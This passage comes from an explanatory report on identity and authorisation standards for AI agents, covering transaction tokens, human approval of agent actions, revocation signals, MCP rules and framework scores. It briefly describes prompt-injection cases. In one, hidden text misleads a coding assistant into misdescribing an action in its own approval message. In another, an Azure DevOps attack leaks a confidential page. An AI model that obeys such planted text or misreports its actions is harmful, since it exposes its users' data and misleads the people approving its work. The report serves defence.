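An access token usually permits a kind of action, such as reading complaints, for as long as it lasts, whereas a transaction token covers a single piece of work. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, explains that a transaction token records who started the work, for what purpose and with what details. The token is valid only inside one company because it can reveal how the company's systems are arranged. Under a proposal from this summer, the company's authorisation server would exchange the token for a grant that omits the internal details, and the agent would take this grant to the partner company.

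Another early draft lets a service require a person's approval before it acts. DeCock, whose employer Duende sells identity software, gives the example of an agent that tries to transfer $5,000. The bank refuses and returns a signed description of the transfer. The agent passes this on but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. Once the account holder approves, the authorisation server issues a token for exactly that transfer, and the agent tries again.

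This measure would do more against planted text than any other in this section. If hidden text has already misled a coding assistant, the assistant's own approval message may misdescribe the action. With this measure, the service that will carry out the action provides the description. In the Azure DevOps attack, the engineer could have seen that the assistant was about to start a pipeline in another project.

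However, the service has to choose which actions need approval. Reviewers post comments all day, so Azure DevOps might not have required approval for the comment that leaked the confidential page. If it required approval for every comment, engineers would soon approve comments without reading them.

### Ending a session everywhere

Shared signals could shorten the day's delay that Cross App Access leaves after an administrator bars an assistant. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three standards for reporting security events between companies as they happen. The Shared Signals Framework covers how reports are delivered, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and RISC covers accounts that someone may have taken over.

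If a thief steals an employee's laptop, the appliance firm's identity provider can send a signed message to every service subscribed to its signals. According to DeCock, CAEP defines eight kinds of event, including a revoked session, a changed credential and a device that no longer meets the company's rules. The database provider could respond to the message by cancelling the assistant's 24-hour token at once.

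How well this works depends on the service that receives the signal. A database that checks signed tokens on its own would also need a list of the cancelled ones. A service might end the employee's own session but leave active a token that a supplier holds on the employee's behalf. Providers already differ on whether a password change cancels such tokens, and a common message format doesn't make them respond the same way.

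A signal also can't help before someone has noticed the theft. The known exports from Salesforce in the Drift case had ended about two days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, so a faster signal on 20 August wouldn't have saved those records. It could have prompted other services to revoke their Drift tokens that day, but only if Salesloft had realised those tokens were at risk too.

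Companies have shown that the signals can work between products. Google, IBM and Okta were among nine companies that demonstrated implementations in early 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real time digital identity security signals*. OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that the first tests against the final standards took place in October 2025.

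But the standards leave many choices to each developer, so two products can both comply and still fail to exchange signals. A further document, the CAEP Interoperability Profile, would narrow these choices. Its final review was under way when the working group decided on 15 September 2026 to revise it and start again, according to OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The new process takes at least 89 days:

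15 days (group review) + 60 days (public review) + 14 days (vote) = 89 days

The vote couldn't have ended before 13 December, even if the group had restarted the process on the day of its decision. A buyer who needs these signals now should test them between its own products.

### How far the other standards have got

Identity chaining is the closest to completion. By late October 2026, it was waiting for an editor to prepare it for publication. The IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026) record lists working software from Okta, Auth0, Ping Identity and the open-source project Keycloak, some of it specifically for Cross App Access.

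Cross App Access was still a working draft in late October. Parecki and colleagues last revised it on 21 May, and it was due to expire on 22 November unless they renewed it. Companies have already adopted it and may have to change their products if the final rules differ.

MCP has adopted the Cross App Access grant in an extension for central approval. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, a developer's guide (Raj, 2026), dates the extension to 18 June. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, the extension makes the employer's identity provider the authority on which MCP servers staff can use. MCP products can leave it out because it is an extension.

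MCP's July revision also requires applications to check which authorisation server sent a response. This prevents a mix-up attack, in which a malicious server tricks an application into handing over a login code that a legitimate server issued. MCP also ties each token to the server it is meant for, so a malicious MCP server can't reuse the token elsewhere. These rules protect credentials on the way to the right server, but they don't stop anyone from stealing them from storage.

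*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying existing standards to agents' identities in general instead of inventing new ones. Employees of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta helped write it, which makes wide adoption more plausible. However, the draft is advice that nobody would have to follow.

Vendors may soon have too many proposals to choose from. A participant in a June IETF meeting had used the AI model Claude to find drafts on agents and delegation (IETF, 2026). It found 32 from the previous six months, including seven on the mechanics of delegation, an amount that was "overwhelming" according to the minutes. If large vendors pick different drafts, their agents won't be able to verify one another.

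The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could help settle on one approach, but its January request for comments doesn't set a standard.

### Scores for 16 security frameworks

Companies also use shared security frameworks, which list risks and recommend safeguards. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to NIST's request, scored 16 of these frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems in nine categories.

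No framework covered most of the threats in any category. The Agentic Security Initiative, run by the software security non-profit OWASP, scored highest overall, at 65.3%, and did best on designing agents. A US Defense Department toolkit did best on developing and operating them. Across all the frameworks, coverage was weakest for non-determinism (an agent may act differently on the same input) and data leakage. Five threats appeared in none of the frameworks.

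It seems odd that a framework could cover 65.3% overall but less than half of every category. The likely explanation is that the percentage is an average score and not a share of threats covered. Each threat could earn one of three scores, apparently 1, 2 or 3, and Nguyen and colleagues expected an average of at least 2. If 65.3% is a share of the maximum, OWASP's average was just under that:

0.653 × 3 ≈ 1.96

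On this scale, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 1 out of 3, or 33%. Measured from that minimum, OWASP's project earned about 48% of the available points:

(1.96 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.48

By the same measure, the average framework earned about 12% on non-determinism, where the mean score was 1.231.

The list of threats has weaknesses too. An AI model proposed about 1,700 candidates, and a single certified professional did the first review. The researchers told the model to avoid risks that NIST's publications already covered, so the list left out much of what older frameworks, including NIST's own, were written for. Those frameworks were bound to do badly as a result.

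The scores also measure what a document covers, not whether a company that follows it suffers fewer attacks. A plain average gives a browser extension that captures keystrokes in an approval window the same weight as a planted instruction that spreads between agents. The comparison is a reasonable argument for consulting more than one framework, but the ranking deserves little confidence.

### Warnings through industry groups

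Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which passes reports of attacks among its members. From these reports, a company can learn of an attack happening this week, which it can't learn from a framework. The reports often include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an internet address or the hash of a malicious file. A common format called STIX lets security software read them automatically. Colour labels, known as the Traffic Light Protocol, show how widely recipients may share a report, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone).

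Companies and governments publish indicators as well. After the Drift thefts, Google's analysts and the FBI released IP addresses the intruder had used, so any client could search its own Salesforce logs for them. Clients can run such a search even if the supplier is slow to say who was affected.

Indicators go out of date when an attacker rents a new server. They are also of little use against planted text, since an attacker can reword a hidden comment and the requests come from the same agent as legitimate ones. Membership also has gaps, because Drift's clients came from many industries and an AI start-up may not belong to any centre.

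A company also can't learn from an indicator which of its keys a thief has taken. A RISC signal can identify the account at risk, but it reaches only services that agreed beforehand to receive it. OpenAI and Hugging Face mention no such arrangement in their published reports. If they had routinely shared information about stolen keys, they might have connected their two investigations sooner.

### What wider visibility costs

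Yang, Xu and colleagues note that monitoring more of a system can improve detection but concentrates sensitive information and control with whoever does the monitoring. Cross App Access has both effects. The identity provider's records would show which services each employee's assistant uses and how often. An employer may be entitled to know this, but the vendor that runs the identity provider could see it for thousands of employers.

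The draft limits some of this exposure. It advises identity providers to leave unnecessary identifiers out of a grant, because the assistant can read them. It also forbids services from using the scheme's public settings to list the identity providers they accept, because the list could reveal who their customers are. An app can instead prove its identity to a service and ask whether the service would accept a grant from one particular provider.

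The largest concern is that an intruder who controlled the identity provider could approve access to every connected service. Much of this danger already exists, because such an intruder could sign in as any employee. Cross App Access would also let the intruder copy data through apps automatically and at high speed, but only with the credentials of an approved app. This added risk seems smaller than that of leaving long-lived tokens at dozens of suppliers, at least for a company that already relies on one identity provider.

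An outage is harder to avoid. If access tokens last five minutes, every assistant stops soon after the identity provider does. With 24-hour tokens, assistants can work through a short outage, but a thief can also use a stolen token for up to a day. Revocation signals let a company use longer-lived tokens and cancel them early, unless the same outage also stops the signals.

An intruder who took over a sender could also cause an outage by sending false signals that log out all its customers' users at once. A receiving service could wait for confirmation before acting on thousands of revocations, but a real breach such as Composio's would also produce thousands, and waiting would give the thief more time.

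Companies can reduce the conflict with privacy by sharing information about keys without sharing the contents of emails and records. A broker could send each provider hashes of the stolen tokens that provider had issued. The provider could then find and cancel the matching tokens without learning anything about the broker's other customers. Anyone who intercepted the list would get no working tokens.
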